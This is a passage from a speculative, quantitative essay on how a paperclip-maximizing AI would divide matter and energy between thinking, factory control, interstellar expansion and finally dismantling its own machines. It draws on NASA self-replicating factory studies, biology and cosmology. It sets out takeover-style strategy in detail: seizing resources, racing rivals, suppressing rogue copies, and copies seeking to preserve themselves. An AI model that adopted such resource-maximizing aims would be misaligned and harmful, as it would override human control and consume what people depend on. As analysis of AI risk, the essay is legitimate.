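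He expects natural selection to take over unless a central authority enforces the goal. A machine that spent slightly more energy on copying itself and slightly less on paperclips would leave more descendants, and so might one that saved material by making smaller clips. Paperclip-making could eventually become a useless inherited habit. The machines might also develop love, tribalism and hatred, or something that works like them.

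This could be a world full of thought, but it would no longer contain a paperclip maximizer, because the machines would have stopped choosing whatever leads to the most paperclips. A maximizer that saw this coming would try to prevent it. So we can learn from the evolving machines what might happen if a maximizer lost control of its parts, but very little about how much thinking it would choose to do.

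Evolution wouldn't necessarily make the machines cleverer either. The commenter who argued from perfect play gave the example of Core War, a game in which small programs try to destroy one another inside a simulated computer. The winners are often very simple programs that copy themselves or attack quickly. Intelligence uses a lot of resources, but in many simulations where agents evolve to be cleverer, thinking doesn't use up the agents' own resources. The commenter suspected that if it did, the agents would stay extremely simple.

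Arun expects that a central controller would make the civilization resemble a single organism, whose parts cooperate as selflessly as the cells of a body. If all the machines ran identical software, they might cooperate almost perfectly. The controller might also deliberately run different software on different machines, to test competing approaches and keep whatever worked best.

A maximizer would keep that variety, along with play, art and boredom, only while it expected to learn something from them. The story's writer defended boredom by pointing to Lévy flights, a search pattern of many short moves and occasional long jumps, and said that coast guards and fruit flies both use it because it is mathematically optimal. But the pattern suits a searcher that doesn't know where its targets are. A searcher with a good map would go straight to them, and one that had already found them all would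 stop searching.

Arun could still be right about the richness even if the thinking share is tiny. Turning an Earth's mass of hydrogen into one-gram clips would release enough energy to run about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> human brains for 1,300 years each. If the maximizer used a ten-billionth of that energy to think, as efficiently as a human brain does, it would do over 200 million times as much thinking as all the people who have ever lived. Another commenter predicted that books about a paperclip maximizer's life could be far more interesting than everything humans have written, and somebody replied that there might be nobody there to enjoy it.

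Arun also expects some parts of a controlled civilization to go rogue, as cells do in cancer. The controller would destroy many of them, but it might leave a few alone if destroying them would use more resources than they do. A small ecosystem of rogue machines could then survive inside the civilization, like viruses, some of which may have begun as genetic material that escaped from cells.

A maximizer would have a strong reason to catch rogue machines early. If a one-tonne machine and all its descendants each made one copy a year, they could turn the Earth into copies in about 73 years. Destroying the first machine would save nearly all of that matter, so tolerating it makes sense only if something keeps its descendants from multiplying.

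Readers of *The Last Paperclip* had a similar disagreement. One was sure that once the probes started turning one another into paperclips, any that cared more about survival would kill the rest and begin a new cycle of life. Another replied that evolution requires copies to differ in heritable ways that affect their success, and enough generations for selection to act. A one-tonne machine needs only about 126 doublings to convert the ordinary matter of a large galaxy, and bacteria in a rich broth can double that many times in two days. However, the story's probes rebuild themselves thousands of times over billions of years, so they copy their designs more often than the number of doublings suggests.

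Error checking could remove most of the variation that evolution needs. If each machine carries a 256-bit fingerprint of its correct design, a random copying error has about one chance in 10<sup>77</sup> of leaving the fingerprint unchanged. Even after 10<sup>50</sup> faulty copies, the chance that any had passed the check would be about one in 10<sup>27</sup>. The check itself could break, and it wouldn't stop a machine from changing its design on purpose. A maximizer that let its probes adapt to local conditions would therefore face more risk than one that made them all the same, and would have to spend some of its computing inspecting the changes.

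## How much computing routine production needs

A maximizer that had stopped looking for better ways to make paperclips would still have routine control to do, including inspecting copies. How much computing routine control takes depends on which jobs need fresh reasoning rather than a stored procedure.

A mechanical paperclip machine needs no computer, because gears and cams are enough to cut a piece of wire and bend it three times. But something has to supply the wire, replace worn parts and eventually build another machine.

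In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his informal version, in which a machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts and builds the copy "without really understanding what it is doing". It reads from a memory tape which part to look for, picks up a part, tests whether it is the right one, and throws it back if it isn't. When the new machine is complete, the old one copies its tape onto the new machine's blank tape and switches it on.

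Von Neumann's machine gets its parts free, though. A paperclip factory would have to start from rock, and from different rock in different places.

### The jobs that remain

Steering machines is the most frequent job and the easiest to automate. The controller only needs to follow a stored procedure, check where the tool is after each move, and correct any error. This computing recurs with every clip, but each clip may need very little. If a factory used a billion operations to steer its machines through making one office paperclip, the AI chips of 2026 would use about a thousandth of a joule. Turning hydrogen into the iron for that clip releases about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> joules.

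Adapting to a new place takes more thought. Freitas and Zachary (1981) note that whether a factory can make all its own parts depends on the local soil. If one element is scarce there, the factory might have to process ten kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. *LMF Mining Robots*, an appendix to the 1982 NASA volume, lists six tasks that are enough for mining on the Moon, including strip mining, hauling and towing. Robots on Mars or Titan might also have to drill, tunnel and blast.

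A stored procedure isn't enough the first time a factory operates in a new kind of place. The agent has to work out a new method, which counts as cognition, but it does this only once for each kind of place. After that, it surveys each new site and chooses from a library of known methods.

Even an agent that redid its design work from scratch in every star system would lose very little, because a million years of human-level design work takes no more energy than the agent gets from making a few hundred kilograms of clips.

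The amount of repair work grows with the number of machines and how long they run, but most faults are familiar and a stored procedure can handle them. The procedure can be crude, because a factory that builds its own machines can scrap a faulty one and reuse the material without diagnosing the fault. The agent needs new reasoning only for faults it has never seen, especially a flaw shared by all machines of one design. It has to solve each problem once, although factories in distant galaxies would have to solve it separately or wait millions of years for the answer.

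Some factories of the 1970s already divided the work in a similar way. Freitas and Zachary describe an Ingersoll-Rand system in which one IBM mainframe ran six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor worked each shift, presumably to deal with whatever the program couldn't. Doing the same work by hand would have taken about 30 machines and 30 operators.

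Scheduling means working out which machine does what, and when. A perfect schedule for a large factory may be practically impossible to find, but simple rules often come close, as they do when finding the shortest route through a list of towns. The computing needed could grow faster than the factory if every machine's schedule depended on every other's, so engineers split the problem up. In the design Freitas and Gilbreath describe, a central computer directs sector computers, which direct the smaller systems below them. A warehouse between the workshops and the assembly robots lets one side keep working when the other stops. If each computer supervises ten others, the supervisors add only about 11 percent to the number of computers, however large the factory becomes.

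### Correcting copying errors

A machine can copy a design without reasoning, as long as it has a procedure for finding and fixing errors. It can detect a faulty copy with a 256-bit fingerprint. To repair the copy, it needs some extra information, and the simplest way to provide it is to repeat the data.

Suppose that each stored bit has one chance in 100 of being wrong. The machine stores every bit three times and goes by the majority. It gets the wrong answer only if at least two of the three copies are wrong. With *p* = 0.01, the chance of that is

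$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3\approx 0.0003$$

So three times the storage makes each bit about 34 times as reliable. The gain from adding more copies is much greater.

| Copies of each bit | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million |

Each extra pair of copies makes a mistake roughly 30 times less likely. The number of copies the agent needs therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of bits it protects.

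Suppose the agent has 10<sup>20</sup> factories, each with a blueprint of 10<sup>15</sup> bits. With 49 copies of every bit, the expected number of wrong bits across all the factories is 0.05. At the density of diamond memory, the 49 copies in each factory would weigh about a millionth of a gram. Repetition is also wasteful, because at this error rate information theory allows codes that need only about 9 percent more storage than the blueprint.

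Errors also build up over time. If one bit in 100 flips every century, the factory must compare the copies and rewrite the wrong ones each century. That makes ten million checks over a billion years, and ten more copies of each bit would be enough to protect the data through all of them. Even if the hardware used a million times Landauer's minimum for every bit it rewrote, and rewrote every copy each time, one check would take less than 200 joules.

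This arithmetic holds only if the copies fail independently. A burst of radiation could damage all of them at once, and a fault in the vote-counting circuit would make the result unreliable however many copies there were. The factory can reduce these risks by keeping copies far apart and comparing its blueprint with those of neighbouring factories.

### A self-replicating factory on the Moon

Engineers at a 1980 NASA summer study came closest to a practical estimate of the computing needed for routine control. They designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed" and build everything it needed, including copies of itself, from lunar soil. They assumed it would produce its own mass in machinery every year. Its central computer would coordinate production, scheduling, inspection and repairs, and would have to respond instantly to emergencies.

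Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for the main parts of the seed:

| Part | Mass (kg) | Power (kW) | Bits needed to operate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining robots | 4,400 | up to 10 | 4–7 × 10<sup>8</sup> |
| Chemical plant | 15,300–76,400 | 380–11,000 | 9 × 10<sup>7</sup> |
| Workshops that make parts | 137–20,400 | 0.3–345 | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4,000 | 40 | 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
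| Solar panels | 22,000 | – | 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> |
| Central computer | 2,200 | 37 | – |
| Whole seed | 63,100–145,600 | 470–11,500 | 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> |

The central computer therefore made up 2.2 percent of the planned 100 tonnes. It also used 2.2 percent of the planned 1.7 megawatts, or between 0.3 and 8 percent across the power range. Its memory had to hold 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes), less than an ordinary phone holds now. More than a third of this was a map of the landing site.

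A factory that copies itself also has to make its own computer chips. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) estimates that the chip plant would have a mass of about 7 tonnes and use 20 kilowatts. Counting this plant as part of control raises control's share of the factory's mass to about 9 percent and its share of the power to about 3 percent.

The chemical plant used most of the power but needed less than 1 percent of the operating bits, while the workshops needed nearly two thirds. The amount of control a system needs seems to depend on how many different things it makes rather than on how much energy it uses. This suggests that a factory would need less control while making only paperclips than while copying itself.

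Freitas and Zachary assume that the computer would grow in proportion to the factory. After growing a thousandfold, the factory would have a two-gigawatt power supply and 1,000 times the seed's memory, so control would take the same share as before. Much of that memory would hold duplicates, though, since every part of the factory could use the same building instructions.

Freitas and Gilbreath call the figures crude and think the computing requirement is probably an overestimate. It may instead be an underestimate, because it counts bits without specifying how many operations per second the robots need, and because nobody has built a factory like this. If 100 robots each needed as much computing as a human brain, by Sharma's rough figure, their computers would use a megawatt on 2026 chips, or 37 percent of the enlarged power budget. With computers as efficient as the brain, they would use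 only two kilowatts, about 0.1 percent.

### What organisms spend on control

Living things also have to carry out known procedures without wasting energy. According to *The restless brain*, the adult human brain is about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses 20 percent of its energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the brain's share of resting energy at about 8 percent in anthropoid primates (monkeys, apes and humans) generally and only 3 to 4 percent in most mammals. Human brains do a lot besides routine control, so the brain of a mouse or a deer, which still has to steer a complicated body through an unpredictable world, is probably a better guide to a factory robot's needs.

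The brain's share of resting energy also falls with age, from about 87 percent in newborns to 44 percent at age five and 20 to 25 percent in adults. That looks a little like front-loading the learning, although babies also have large brains for their size.

Brains use a lot of energy partly because they can't shut down. *The restless brain* reports that working on a task often adds less than 5 percent to the brain's resting energy use. *Neuroscience of Behavior* attributes a substantial part of this constant activity to maintaining plans, predictions and goals. A factory's computers could instead keep their plans in memory and switch off until something needed attention.

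Cells control themselves without a brain, by switching genes on and off, and this seems to take little energy. Growing bacteria use 75 to 90 percent of their energy to make proteins, according to *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*. Some of those proteins are regulators, so this figure doesn't show how much energy control takes on its own. In plants, animals and fungi, cells may use extra energy to regulate their genes more precisely. According to *Eukaryotic gene regulation at equilibrium, or non?*, this is most likely a small fraction of the energy a cell uses, and is worthwhile if it prevents the larger waste of making the wrong proteins.

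Bacteria often control their genes crudely. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* found that many genes, with varied functions, are active all the time or follow the cell's growth rate. But control takes up a larger share of the genome in cells with more abilities. According to *A Toolbox Model of Evolution of Metabolic Pathways*, the number of regulators in bacteria and similar cells grows with the square of the number of genes, so a cell with twice as many genes has about four times as many regulators. A maximizer with a billion identical factories would have no more variety to control than one with a single factory, and would need more control for each machine only if it used many different designs.

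The sea squirt isn't the only animal that loses nervous tissue it no longer needs. A barnacle larva has a fairly elaborate nervous system, which it uses to swim around and find a place to settle. Part of this system degenerates after the larva settles, and the adults of one species have only about 200 neurons, according to *Comparative neuroanatomy suggests repeated reduction of neuroarchitectural complexity in Annelida*. Losing the nervous system completely is much rarer. *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems* reports only two cases among animals, both in parasites, which live off a host that still has one. An animal that has to look after itself seems to keep some control tissue even when its life is very simple.

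### Whether intelligence fades once everything works

Karl Schroeder applied a similar idea to whole civilizations in his science-fiction novel *Permanence* (2002) to answer Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations even though the Galaxy is old enough to have produced many. The astronomer Milan Ćirković examined this answer as a scientific hypothesis in an essay also called *Permanence* (2005).

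In the novel, consciousness evolves because it helps a species deal with situations it couldn't foresee. Anything the species masters becomes instinctive, as walking and throwing did for humans. A species that truly mastered physics and engineering could therefore maintain its technology without thinking about it. Intelligence would then give no advantage, and natural selection would gradually remove it. The technology would also be lost eventually, when a war or breakdown interrupted it. One character compares humans with crocodiles in a swamp. Humans could keep the swamp drained for a long time, but when the pumps eventually failed, the crocodiles would take over again because they need only swim and eat.

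Ćirković notes that an organism can be perfectly adapted to its environment but no better than that, which is the biological equivalent of a ceiling on the yield. He also reports a suggestion by the Russian astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov that intelligence needs new information about the world, so if the world contains only a finite amount, intelligence must end when it has processed everything. Lipunov first published the idea in a short story under the pen name Vladimir Khlumov.

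Part of this argument fits a paperclip maximizer well. As the agent masters a task, it can replace reasoning with a stored procedure, so most of its computing could shift from thinking to routine control. For much the same reason, Yudkowsky expects the agent to end up repeating its best method.

The claim that intelligence would disappear altogether doesn't carry over so easily. Natural selection can remove a brain that an animal's descendants will need a thousand generations later, but a maximizer can foresee that it might need to think again. It could store a complete copy of its mind and run it only when its sensors detected something that its procedures didn't cover. In diamond memory the copy would weigh almost nothing. Even if storing and guarding it used a trillionth of a factory's output, that would be worthwhile as long as there was more than one chance in a trillion that only fresh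 thinking could save the factory.

Ćirković thinks Schroeder's argument is weak on planning. He says a civilization could build "concentric rings" of safety mechanisms, each taking over when the one before it fails. Every mechanism would fail eventually, but he sees no clear reason why the civilization couldn't keep adding new ones. He also doubts that gradual adaptation can account for sudden catastrophes like the mass extinctions on Earth. His later review, *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), says the hypothesis has many difficulties.

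If the safeguards failed, Schroeder's argument would apply in full, because selection would favour machines that dropped their stored minds and error checks. The agent therefore has a reason to keep a minimum of control running even when nothing has gone wrong for a million years.

### A rough range

Routine control would probably use 1 to 10 percent of the production machinery's energy. The brains of most mammals and the computers in the NASA design both use a share within this range. The share could be over a third if factory robots needed computing on the scale of a human brain and ran on inefficient chips, or much less than 1 percent in a factory that only bent wire.

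Computing would take a much smaller share of all the free energy if each clip weighed a gram. The central computer on the Moon would use about 12,000 joules per gram of machinery the factory made, or 15 parts in a billion of the energy released by fusing hydrogen into a gram of iron. Even 100 robots with brain-sized computers would use less than one part in a million. The agent could recover the matter in the computers, but the loss would be tiny even if it didn't. After 10,000 years the lunar factory would have made a million tonnes of product with 2.2 tonnes of computer.

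The main uncertainty is how small a paperclip can be. Suppose the agent makes clips of 1,000 carbon atoms and needs 1,000 operations to place each atom. A gram of clips then takes 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while fusing hydrogen into a gram of carbon releases about 7 × 10<sup>11</sup> joules.

| Computer | Energy to control one gram of clips | Compared with the fusion energy |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2026 | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> J | 70 times as much |
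| As efficient as a human brain | 10<sup>11</sup> J | 14% |
| Landauer's minimum at room temperature | 5 × 10<sup>6</sup> J | 0.0007% |

Computing uses up this energy, so on 2026 chips the agent would run out of energy long before it ran out of carbon. It could avoid this with a "broadcast architecture", proposed by nanotechnology researchers, in which one computer sends the same instructions to many simple machines at once. With a million machines for each computer, even 2026 chips would need only 0.007 percent of the fusion energy. The machines could no longer respond individually to mistakes, so the agent would have to find the bad clips afterwards or accept some waste. A chemical process in which the atoms arrange themselves, as they do when a crystal grows, might work better because it needs almost no control.

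## When to think, when to expand and when to dismantle the computers

Routine control has to run for as long as the factories do, but the agent can choose when to think. Thinking first lets it apply each discovery to more material, but some material drifts out of reach while it waits.

### What a thousand years of planning costs

Space is expanding, and some galaxies are so far away that light leaving here today would never reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, uses the term "affectable universe" for the region we can still reach or influence. This region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Each year the radius shrinks by about one light year, and about three more galaxies move out of reach.

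Each year of delay puts three galaxies out of the agent's reach. That is thousands of stars every second, but only about one part in 5 billion of the total it could reach. A thousand years of planning would therefore lose it one part in 5 million, so the planning is worthwhile if it raises the final number of clips by more than 0.00002 percent.

The table extends this to longer delays, using Ord's estimates of the loss.

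| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost | Rise in yield that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 25% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 400% |

These proportions are nearly the same for any travel speed between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light. They assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord says the evidence for the model is strong but not conclusive, and that the limits might not hold if a very different model replaced it.

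The stars also burn fuel while the agent waits. In a thousand years the Sun turns about one part in 100 million of its mass from hydrogen into helium. The agent loses some energy this way, but it could still make clips from the helium.

Omohundro's point that an early improvement brings benefits for longer seems to favour planning first. He also expects a system to acquire resources quickly, because it can then use them for longer and can keep others from taking them. The two aims conflict only if the agent can't acquire resources while it thinks.

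Suppose it did have to, and that after *t* years of thought its best design wasted a fraction 1/*t* of the material. One more year of thought would save about 1/*t*<sup>2</sup> of the material and lose one part in 5 billion of the galaxies. The saving and the loss are equal after about 71,000 years. By then the agent would be wasting 14 parts in a million of its material and would have lost 14 parts in a million of the galaxies by waiting.

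The agent could launch its probes and carry on thinking. A probe travelling at 80 percent of the speed of light takes 1.25 billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away, and a radio signal takes a billion. Ignoring the expansion of space, the agent would have 250 million years after the launch to design a better factory and send the plans, and they would still arrive by the time the probe did. The probe would need a receiver and some way to check that the plans were genuine.

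The agent should therefore delay a launch only for improvements that it can't send to the probes later, such as a faster probe. A 1 percent gain in speed is worth a delay of about 150 million years, because it adds about 3 percent to the volume within reach. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fleet that left a billion years from now at 99 percent of the speed of light would reach over four times as many galaxies as one that left today at 80 percent.

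The agent could also do both. The slower fleet needs only six hours of sunlight, so the agent could launch it at once as insurance and send a faster one when it was ready. If the second fleet left a thousand years later, it would overtake the first after about 4,200 years. But the agent would want to be sure the first fleet had the right goals, because a mistake would create a rival with a head start.

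The agent would lose more by delaying if it had rivals. Suppose that expanding civilizations arise about a billion light years apart and that each keeps whatever it reaches first. The boundary between two of them then lies about 500 million light years from each, and each year the agent delays moves the boundary up to half a light year closer to it. The agent loses about three billionths of its volume per year of delay, or three millionths over a thousand years, which is 15 times as much as without neighbours.

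A rival at home would be worse still. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) finds that if two groups from the same species race to settle the universe and can see each other's plans, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. He also finds it effective to expand slowly nearby first, then use the resources gained there to expand quickly to distant places.

### Growth before product

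Sandberg's strategy raises the more general question of how long the agent should put its output into growth before it makes any clips. Optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a process over time, gives a clear answer in simple cases.

A hypothetical factory starts with one tonne of machinery. Each tonne of machinery makes a tonne of product a year, which can be either paperclips or more machinery. The factory will run for exactly ten years, and its machinery is worthless afterwards.

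| Plan | Paperclips after ten years (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Only clips from the start | 10 |
| Half clips, half machinery throughout | 147 |
| Machinery for 5 years, then clips | 742 |
| Machinery for 8 years, then clips | 5,962 |
| Machinery for 9 years, then clips | 8,103 |
| Machinery for 9.5 years, then clips | 6,680 |

The best plan is to make only machinery until one year before the end, and then only clips. The factory can make either a tonne of machinery or a tonne of clips, and the machinery will go on to make more than a tonne of clips only if more than a year is left.

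Splitting the output is never best in this example, because if machinery is the better use of one tonne, it is the better use of every tonne. This depends on the goal being linear and on each new machine being as productive as the last. Mathematicians call a plan that jumps from one extreme to the other "bang-bang".

Colonies of wasps, bumblebees and some other bees that live for only one season solve a similar problem. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (2007) describes the classic model, which Macevicz and Oster developed. A queen founds a colony alone in spring. The colony can raise workers, which help raise more young, or males and future queens. Only the males and queens pass on the colony's genes, so the best plan produces the most of them by the end of the season.

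Suppose that each worker can raise *c* young a day and has a probability μ of dying each day. A new worker with *s* days of the season left will then raise on average

$$\frac{c}{\mu}\left(1-e^{-\mu s}\right)$$

young. The colony should keep raising workers as long as this is more than one, since a worker takes as much food to raise as a male or queen in the model. The best time to switch is when it equals one, which happens with

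$$s=\frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{c}{c-\mu}$$

days to go.

The 2007 study gives figures for *Lasioglossum malachurum*, a bee that nests in the ground near Würzburg in Germany and has about 50 days a year for foraging. A worker raises about 0.15 young a day and has about a 5 percent chance of dying each day. The formula puts the switch to raising males and queens about eight days before the end of the season. The model predicts about 40 males and queens per colony, which is typical of real colonies. A founder that raised only males and queens from the first day would produce fewer than three.

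A thesis on the same problem, *Optimal time–energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, describes two species of wasp that do switch suddenly. But many other species, including *Lasioglossum malachurum*, switch gradually. Biologists often explained this as a hedge against a season of uncertain length. But when the 2007 study added realistic variation in season length to the model, the best plan was still an abrupt switch, only a little earlier. A gradual change was best only when the variation was extreme.

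Diminishing returns are another possible explanation. The thesis finds that raising workers and queens at the same time can be best if each extra unit of investment adds less than the last. A paperclip maximizer would also face diminishing returns. For example, once its solar collectors surrounded the Sun, more collectors would add nothing.

Unlike an insect colony, the maximizer also has no winter to prepare for. It can keep working until it runs out of material or free energy, or until the remaining material drifts out of reach. And while a colony can't turn old workers into queens, the maximizer can turn its machines into paperclips.

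Recycling moves the switch closer to the end. If the factory in the example could recover 90 percent of its machinery as clips, each tonne of machinery would still yield 0.9 tonnes of clips on the last day. A new tonne of machinery would need to make only 0.1 tonnes of clips before then to be worth building, so the factory should switch 0.1 years, or about five weeks, before the end. It would finish with 19,930 tonnes of clips, more than twice as many as without recycling. Both figures assume that dismantling is quick. If the factory could recover everything, it should keep growing until the last moment.

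### Growing before thinking

Growth can also make thinking much faster, because the agent can build computers as well as factories. Suppose a plan would take the computers in a small seed factory a million years to work out. If the factory doubles in size every year, it will have a million times as many computers after 20 years and could then finish the plan in one more year. The 21-year delay would lose the agent only four parts in a billion of the galaxies it could have reached.

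The agent can first expand using crude methods, then do most of its thinking on the larger stock of computers, and only then start making clips. It can recycle any early machines that are poorly designed.

The agent would still need to think a little beforehand, to get growth started and to avoid mistakes that would spread with every copy. Finding a faster way to grow would be worth little. Shortening each of the 20 doublings by a tenth would save two years, which is worth about one part in 2.5 billion. Those two years could matter far more if the agent had a rival.

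Expansion between galaxies would follow a similar pattern. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations at cosmological distances* (2015), spacecraft spend roughly 1,000 to 10,000 years at each galaxy making copies of themselves, then coast for millions of years to the next. A probe therefore spends most of its history travelling, with little energy for thinking. Computers in the settled galaxies behind it would have plenty of energy and could radio their discoveries ahead.

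This cooperation will end when the expansion of space cuts off each group of galaxies (ours has 55) from all the others, which Ord estimates will happen in about 150 billion years. Nearby groups could exchange hundreds of messages and replies before then, but afterwards a discovery in one group couldn't help the rest. The agent should therefore solve the problems it expects to be difficult before the groups are cut off, because afterwards each group would have to solve them separately.

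Thinking takes the least energy much later, however, when the universe is colder. Ord says that most of the computing a civilization could ever do would happen after the groups of galaxies had separated. To benefit from this, a maximizer would have to leave much of its material unconverted for an extremely long time. In that time, encounters between stars would fling some of the smaller ones out of their galaxies, so the maximizer would have to gather its material first or lose part of it.

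### Computers that become paperclips

The simple model of the thinking budget treats every unit spent on thinking as lost. Suppose instead that the agent can recover a fraction *r* of a computer's matter after each working life, say a century. If it uses *n* units of matter as computers, counting a unit again each time it is reused, it loses only (1 − *r*)*n* of them. The total number of clips is

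$$P(n)=[N-(1-r)n]\,e(n)$$

An extra unit of computing now takes away only (1 − *r*) units of future clips, so the best *n* satisfies

$$[N-(1-r)n]\,e'(n)=(1-r)\,e(n)$$

Multiplying both sides by *n*/*e*(*n*) and rearranging gives

$$\frac{(1-r)n}{N}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n}{N}=\frac{1}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The share of matter *used up* by thinking is the same as it was without recycling. The amount that *serves* as computers is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*). With an elasticity of 0.1, for example:

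| Matter recovered | Total use as computers, as a share of the endowment | Matter used up | Clips compared with no recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 18% | 9.1% | 1.07 |
| 90% | 91% | 9.1% | 1.26 |
| 99% | 909% | 9.1% | 1.58 |

In the last row, each atom serves in a computer about nine times on average. If the agent had time for only one working life of its computers, it could still build them from all its matter and later turn 99 percent of that matter into clips.

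The factor of 1/(1 − *r*) is exact only if the elasticity is constant. On the ceiling curve, 1 − 1/*n*, the elasticity falls as the agent thinks more. An agent that recovers all but a millionth of each computer should use about 1,000 times as much matter for thinking as one that recovers nothing, rather than a million times as much, and it would use up about a thousandth as much. With the Earth as its endowment, it would run about 500 kilograms of computers and lose half a gram.

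This calculation covers only matter, not the free energy the agent uses to run the computers and take them apart. If recycling were perfect, matter would not limit thinking, and the agent would stop thinking when it ran short of energy or time or had nothing useful left to find.

The agent also risks losing everything while it waits. A rival might attack, or one fault might spread through every copy of its software. If the chance of such a disaster is one in a billion per century, the agent should think for another century only when it expects this to raise the yield by more than one part in a billion.

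A maximizer with a linear goal has no reason to turn half of its material into clips early in case of disaster, as a cautious person might. If waiting raises the expected number of clips from one tonne of raw material, it does the same for every other tonne, so the agent should wait with all of it. If another century of waiting always seemed worthwhile, the agent would never make any paperclips. In practice, its limited supply of free energy would force it to stop waiting, and it would have to keep enough in reserve for production.

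### The end of *Universal Paperclips*

Frank Lantz's 2017 browser game *Universal Paperclips* puts the player in charge of a paperclip maximizer. The player starts by making clips one click at a time and later builds machines that make them automatically. Growth repeatedly levels off until the player spends money, material or computing on the next invention, so thinking and growth alternate, with no single design phase at the start.

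They can also interfere with each other. Vice noted that a player who picks the wrong upgrades may have to leave the game running for days before making any progress. The machinery can eventually grow almost too large to control.

In the last stage, the player sends self-copying probes into space and decides how good they should be at copying themselves, surviving hazards and fighting. Some probes drift away from their original goal and become enemies. The players' guide at Universal Paperclips Wiki says that probes which copy themselves quickly but fight badly can die faster than they multiply. It recommends a hazard protection score of 5 to 8, because more than that adds little. Once the number of probes is growing steadily, computing is still the main limit on improving them, because improvements require a currency that the player earns from simulated strategy tournaments.

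When no matter is left, the player can scrap the probes, drones and other machinery to make the last few clips, which brings the total to 3 × 10<sup>55</sup>. The player scraps the computer's memory last. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Disassemble Memory* page, this recovers only a trace of wire. The player is left with 100 grams and has to make the final clips by hand, as at the beginning.

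The same order makes sense for a real maximizer. Factories and probes contain far more material than the memory does, and the agent needs its instructions until the rest of the work is finished. But the game avoids the hardest part of the problem, because the player is outside the universe they are converting. A real maximizer would have to make its last clips with a machine made of material that could also become clips.

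### What has to stay until the end

The agent could dismantle most machines with other machines. If they paired off and one machine in each pair dismantled the other, half would remain after every round, and 10<sup>20</sup> machines would be reduced to one after about 67 rounds. Bringing them all together would be impractical, though, so the agent would probably leave one machine in each star system. If each weighed 30 grams, like the copying machine in Armstrong and Sandberg's lighter probes, the machines left in a galaxy with 250 billion stars would weigh 7.5 million tonnes in total, less than one part in 10<sup>30</sup> of the galaxy's ordinary matter.

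The agent would also have to decide which machines to dismantle first. Omohundro expects copies of a system to try to preserve themselves, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Copies that had verified they were identical would have much less reason to disagree about the order, so they could use a simple rule such as serial number.

Some spare machines should stay until late, in case others fail. If a machine has a 1 percent chance of breaking down before it finishes, a site with only that machine would lose, on average, 1 percent of the clips it had left to make. Adding a second, equally reliable machine that fails independently would cut the loss to 0.01 percent. The spare takes up almost no material in the long run, because the first machine can dismantle it at the end.

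How long the guards stay depends on the goal. If the agent wants clips to last, it might keep some machines to look after them. A one-tonne machine guarding a billion tonnes of clips is worth keeping if it prevents the loss of more than a tonne of them. Otherwise the agent should turn it into clips.

The last machine could take most of itself apart, starting with its power supply and any tools it no longer needed, but eventually it would have to remove the arm that was doing the removing. A clever design might avoid this problem. Some alloys return to an earlier shape when warmed, so the machine's frame could be a bundle of wires that bend into paperclips after everything else is finished. The agent would still lose whatever released and heated the wires, unless that part also counted as a paperclip.

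## How the exact goal changes the share spent on thinking

An agent takes its last machine apart for a few more clips only if every further clip counts as much as the one before. Under that linear goal, the marginal rule gives thinking a tiny share if the yield soon nears a ceiling, and several percent or more if the yield keeps rising. The agent may also think with energy it can't use for anything else. Small changes in the wording of the goal can move the share far outside that range.

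### Weight, output and lifetime

An agent that wants the greatest total weight of paperclips would spend only a very small share of its matter on thinking. Making clips smaller doesn't help it, so it can gain only by reaching more matter and wasting less of it. If it already turns 99 percent of the matter it will ever reach into clips, a perfect method would add about 1 percent, so it can't justify using up more than 1 percent of its matter on all further thinking. An agent that wants the greatest number of clips could still multiply its total by 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> by shrinking each clip from one gram to 1,000 carbon atoms.

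Now suppose the agent counts every clip it ever makes, whether or not the clip survives. It can melt a clip down and make it again, so free energy limits the total instead of matter. Melting a gram of iron takes about 1,300 joules, and fusing hydrogen into that gram releases about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup>, enough to remake the clip 600 million times. The agent no longer has surplus energy to think with, because every 1,300 joules it uses for thinking could have been another clip. Thinking gets ε/(1 + ε) of the energy, where ε is the elasticity of yield, instead of nearly all of it. (The agent might soon find that straightening the wire and bending it again takes only a joule or two, if that counts.)

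Yudkowsky's formula multiplies each clip by the number of seconds it lasts. If a clip weighs one gram, the agent therefore loses one clip-second for every second it keeps a gram of matter as a computer instead of a clip. This loss is negligible if clips last for 10<sup>15</sup> years. But if every clip will be gone in 10 billion years, an agent that keeps half of its matter as computers for a billion years loses 5 percent of its clip-seconds.

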